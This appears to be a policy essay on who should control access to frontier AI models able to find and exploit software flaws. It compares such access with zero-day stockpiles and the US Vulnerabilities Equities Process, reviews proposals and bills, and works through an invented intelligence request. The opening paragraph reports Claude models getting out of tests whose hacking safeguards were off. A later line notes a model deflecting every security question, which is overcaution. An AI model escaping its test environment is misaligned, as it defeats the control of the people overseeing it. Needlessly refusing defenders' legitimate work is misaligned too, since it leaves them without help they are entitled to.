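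Anthropic had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the tests. Organisations with privileged access also work with some safeguards off, so a mistake in one of their own tests could have a similar result even if every employee is honest. Because many organisations may use the same testing company, one mistake could cause several incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one outside partner built all four of the tests in which Claude models got out.

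Anthropic found the four cases by searching about 481 million records of its models' work. It would not be able to do this for a model running from stolen weights on someone else's computers.

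## Who should decide on access, and by what rules

A developer can search its records of what people did with a hosted model, but nobody can do that for a stolen exploit or a stolen copy of the weights. The table compares four things that a government, a company or a thief might hold.

| | One exploit | A stockpile | An account on a hosted model | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use for defence | None until the holder tells the maker | None until the holder tells the makers | Finds flaws and helps repair them | The same, without sending code to the developer |
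| Expected life | Often years in the past, probably less now | As long as the holder replaces lost flaws | Until the developer or customer ends it | No limit, but a free model may match it in about six months |
| Who could see misuse | Sometimes the target | Often nobody for years | The developer, if it keeps records | Usually only the person running it |
| Can the owner withdraw it? | No, but a patch makes it useless on updated machines | Only by disclosing the flaws | Yes, but the user keeps any flaws already found | No |

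The comparison with zero-days works best for the model weights, because the owner may not notice a theft and can't undo it. It also works for the interests involved, because the same ability serves spies and defenders, and the people who want to use it can describe its value more easily than anyone can describe the risk to everyone else.

The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) can favour disclosure because disclosing a flaw lets the vendor patch it, which takes it away from everyone. Access to a model has no similarly safe default, since releasing the model to everyone and withholding it from everyone can both help attackers. The closest equivalent to the VEP's default is a rule that users must report the flaws the model finds.

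Decisions about models also go out of date sooner. If open-weight models catch up in six months, a 30-day review takes up about a sixth of the time in which a restriction makes a difference, and a 90-day review takes up half. But mistakes with hosted accounts are easier to correct than a mistaken disclosure by the VEP's board, which can't be undone. A developer can approve a few users for a month, read the records, and then extend or end their access.

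### Published rules or private choices

In 2026 Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal for "Responsible Advanced Access". The proposal compares today's access programmes with the early years of vulnerability disclosure, when researchers sometimes published flaws without warning and makers sometimes denied that the flaws existed. Public rules made both sides more predictable without exposing the flaws. It calls for similar rules on who is eligible to use a hacking model, what users must do in return, who gets access first, who coordinates and who enforces the terms.

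Their best argument is that a developer that chooses its own partners can miss large parts of an industry. Phone networks, power grids and banks run different equipment, and no AI company knows all of it. A company that is left out also can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or a lack of contacts.

All four authors work for Comcast, a telecommunications company that would probably qualify for access under their rules, which favour organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety. They name the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, where one of them has led a working group, as a possible coordinator. Their argument may still be right, but criteria can favour large companies whether or not they are published. Access rules would also have to work within months, while customs for disclosing vulnerabilities took many years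 to develop.

The government's own choices have the same problem. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that Executive Order 14409 gives officials a part in choosing "trusted partners" but no criteria for doing so. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that by August roughly 100 organisations had access and the criteria were still unpublished.

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel objects more to this secrecy than to tiered access. She contrasts the order's classified threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand access to a model. Without shared standards, each developer has to negotiate alone with the US government, and one already in dispute with it can hardly refuse. Foreign customers who can't see the rules have a reason to build their own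 models or use Chinese ones.

The liberal think tank Center for American Progress says secrecy could hide favoritism, for example if an administration gave its own party's national committee early access to a new model and refused the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

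Officials do have a reason to keep the details secret. A published test could show rivals which attacks the NSA worries about, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy answers that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

Hacking ability is harder to reduce to one number. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another American think tank, recommends reviewing any new frontier model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. De Mooy would use such a threshold only for initial screening, because fine-tuning can change what a model does without much more computing. A version that simply refuses less, as GPT-5.6-Cyber does, might never trigger a review based on computing power.

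Hurel accepts that standards bodies are slow. She proposes publishing a few basics now, such as what triggers a review and what makes a partner "trusted", and leaving formal standards for later.

### Government or private judges

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to do much more. *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's playbook for the institute, points out that developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. A developer's own employees may therefore have more access than any customer. Testing of these internally used models is voluntary and uneven.

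They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to negotiate tests of internal models, and they want Congress to give it a legal basis and at least $84 million a year. ODNI would combine companies' risk reports with secret intelligence about foreign threats, which no private body could do alone. CSIS also supports a government review before release, but it would limit the review to 30 days and require a strong justification for any further delay.

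The practical difficulty is CAISI's limited capacity. Its budget in May was under $10 million, so the playbook proposes more than eight times as much. One proposal would make CAISI tests compulsory but let developers release a model if the agency missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that this requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. Without a deadline, though, an understaffed agency could delay a model indefinitely. De Mooy prefers a deadline after which the developer can release the model, unless officials name a legal power to stop it and explain why.

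In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that governments are the only fully legitimate actors with a reason to find flaws, hide them and exploit them. A software company will use Mythos almost entirely for defence, and may fix a flaw that an American agency was secretly using. A government that controls access therefore has a reason to keep the model from that company, and more money wouldn't remove that reason. Ball also asks readers of either party to imagine their opponents with the power to block models.

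He proposes that private, nonpartisan bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, check developers' safety claims. He discloses his affiliation with Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on legislation for such bodies.

Ball is right about the conflict of interest, but it is much weaker for defensive departments such as Commerce and Treasury. So his argument is stronger against the NSA's role under Order 14409 than against government involvement in general. The law firm Ropes & Gray described the decision to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI as significant. Nothing public shows that the White House restricted Mythos to protect a stockpile of vulnerabilities, and the White House has set up Gold Eagle to get flaws fixed.

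Private judges would also have conflicts of interest. They would need developers' cooperation, and if developers also paid them, a strict judge might lose business. Ball predicts that philanthropists without such conflicts will pay once a legal framework exists. Rosen and Covino also want accredited private auditors, so their disagreement with Ball is over how much power the government should keep.

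Ball also usefully suggests that the threshold for holding back a model should never be lower than the ability of the best open-weight model in the world, and should rise whenever a better one comes out. Otherwise the government would be restricting something anyone can download.

### Whether restriction achieves enough

Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, doubted that limiting access would have much effect. He cited Niels Provos, a former Google engineer who used older commercial and open-weight models, coordinated by software, to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. An expert with an old model could apparently do much of what a novice could do with a new one. Uren wanted the government to gather evidence before it regulated. It could count how many zero-days each new model found, how severe they were and whether software makers patched them.

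But Provos's experiment was about finding flaws, and the July tests of Kimi K3 showed a wider gap in building exploits. Restrictions also matter most for people who lack Provos's skill.

Waiting for evidence before restricting access is risky too, because a developer can widen access later but can't take back weights it has published or flaws that users have found. This favours starting with a short restriction while officials collect the figures Uren asked for.

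A restriction that also shuts out defenders wastes much of the time it gains. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which defenders can use advanced AI to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. OpenAI profits from selling that AI, but open-weight models do lag behind the most advanced ones, which supports its basic point. Safeguards can also get in defenders' way. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, critics complained in June that Fable 5 passed every security question to a weaker model.

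### Bills in Congress

Congress has not yet settled who should decide on access. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Four proposals would give officials power over frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) describes the fourth, the Kill Switch Act.

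| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent private evaluators, with no binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Power to slow or halt a model |

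These proposals mainly concern whether a developer may release or run a model, and none appears to set rules for choosing who gets a less restricted version. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the playbook's concern about internal models, because its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff used it. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains that the Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. That would work on a hosted model but not on weights that others have already downloaded.

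### The VEP's rules applied to models

*Written criteria* for model access could cover what an applicant wants to do, how many people depend on the systems it protects, how well it guards its accounts and whether a weaker model would be enough. The VEP's board has to balance its criteria largely by judgment, but a model developer can at least partly test whether a weaker model would be enough by giving the public and restricted versions the same sample tasks and counting how many each completes.

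*A vote by several agencies* would stop the applicant from deciding alone. The VEP lay dormant for years under the NSA, which is a reason not to let an agency that wants access run the process. But a board that meets monthly couldn't vote on every security team's application. It could set rules for companies to apply to routine requests, and vote only on unusual requests and appeals.

Appeals could work better for model access than in the VEP, because rejected applicants know they were rejected, whereas a software's maker and users usually don't know a decision has been made. De Mooy wants developers to get written reasons and an appeal to another authority when the government restricts a model. The same rule could cover hospitals and small security firms that apply for access.

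*Exceptions* need the most care. A confidential agreement between a developer and an intelligence agency could keep a model out of review, as the FBI's contract did for its iPhone hacking tool. A small group with security clearances could hear sensitive requests, and an agency facing an attack could start work at once. The board should still count every such case and review emergency access within days.

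*Periodic review* has apparently changed some of the VEP's decisions, but yearly review would be too slow for a model that a rival can nearly match in six months. Permission could expire after 90 days unless the board renews it. This would reverse the VEP's default, under which an agency can keep a flaw secret until the board decides otherwise. Reviews should also remove restrictions that open-weight models have made pointless.

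*Annual counts* of access decisions would have to include refusals as well as approvals, to avoid a gap like the one in the VEP's figures, which omit the number of flaws retained. A useful report would also state how long decisions took, how many accounts developers closed for misuse, and how many flaws users found, how many they reported and how many they kept secret.

Under De Mooy's proposal, a reviewing body that missed a report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and if it failed repeatedly, Congress would reconsider its powers. The VEP's patchy public reporting supports this proposal.

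### A request from an intelligence agency

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to break into the networks of a foreign missile programme. It asks an AI company for a version of its model that will write exploits without checking whether the target's owner has agreed. The agency wants access for 200 employees for a year and its own copy of the weights. The request and all the results below are invented.

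The agency wants the weights because its instructions to a hosted model would reveal its targets to the provider. This concern is real, since anyone who uses a hosted model has to send data to the provider and trust the provider not to misuse it (ekr, 2026, *AI Security Policy*).

A board with members from both offensive and defensive agencies considers the request. The chair comes from outside the NSA, and the applicant can speak but not vote. The developer can refuse, since its public terms don't cover spying. If it refuses, the request ends, because the board cannot force a company to help.

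In this case the developer is willing, so the board first asks whether the agency needs the unrestricted version. Testers with security clearances try three versions of the model on 20 sample tasks. The public version completes 4, the version for approved red teams completes 9 and the unrestricted version completes 15, so the agency has shown a need. If the red-team version had completed 14, the board would probably have refused the request.

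The board then considers the copy of the weights. One way to compare the risks is

expected weeks of misuse per year = yearly chance of theft × weeks before the thief's advantage ends

Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a year in both cases. With a hosted account, the developer might take two weeks to notice and end the access, so the expected misuse is 0.02 weeks a year. With stolen weights, the advantage might last 26 weeks, until a free model catches up, so the expected misuse is 0.26 weeks a year, or 13 times as much. The formula leaves out how much damage a thief could do each week. The chance of theft might also be lower on the agency's classified computers, but it would have to be one-thirteenth as high to make the expected misuse equal.

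The board refuses to hand over the weights. It offers a hosted version in a separate secure data centre, run by a few of the developer's employees with security clearances. The agency still has to trust those employees, but the rest of the company can't see the agency's targets. An independent inspector can read the records.

Hurel suggests testing government access against established security principles, including least privilege, time limits and proportionality. Following these principles, the board cuts the number of users from 200 to 20 and the access period from a year to 90 days. It limits the work to the missile programme and requires the agency to submit every zero-day it confirms to the VEP, with no exception for confidentiality agreements. The agency must also keep a record of possible flaws it hasn't checked, so that it can't build a reserve outside the VEP.

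After 90 days the model has produced 300 possible flaws, of which the agency has checked 40 and confirmed 25. The VEP's board orders it to disclose the 19 in widely used products and lets it keep the six in specialised military equipment. Before renewing access, the access board sends the 260 unchecked flaws to a defensive agency, which checks them and reports the real ones to the makers unless the VEP's board allows an exception. The public report for the year records one intelligence request approved with conditions, 25 flaws confirmed, 19 disclosed and six kept, without identifying the target.

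The agency could avoid the access board by downloading an open-weight model that is about six months behind and removing its safeguards. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Limits on access can't cover such uses of a model anyone can download. The agency would still have to submit the flaws it found to the VEP, whichever model it used.
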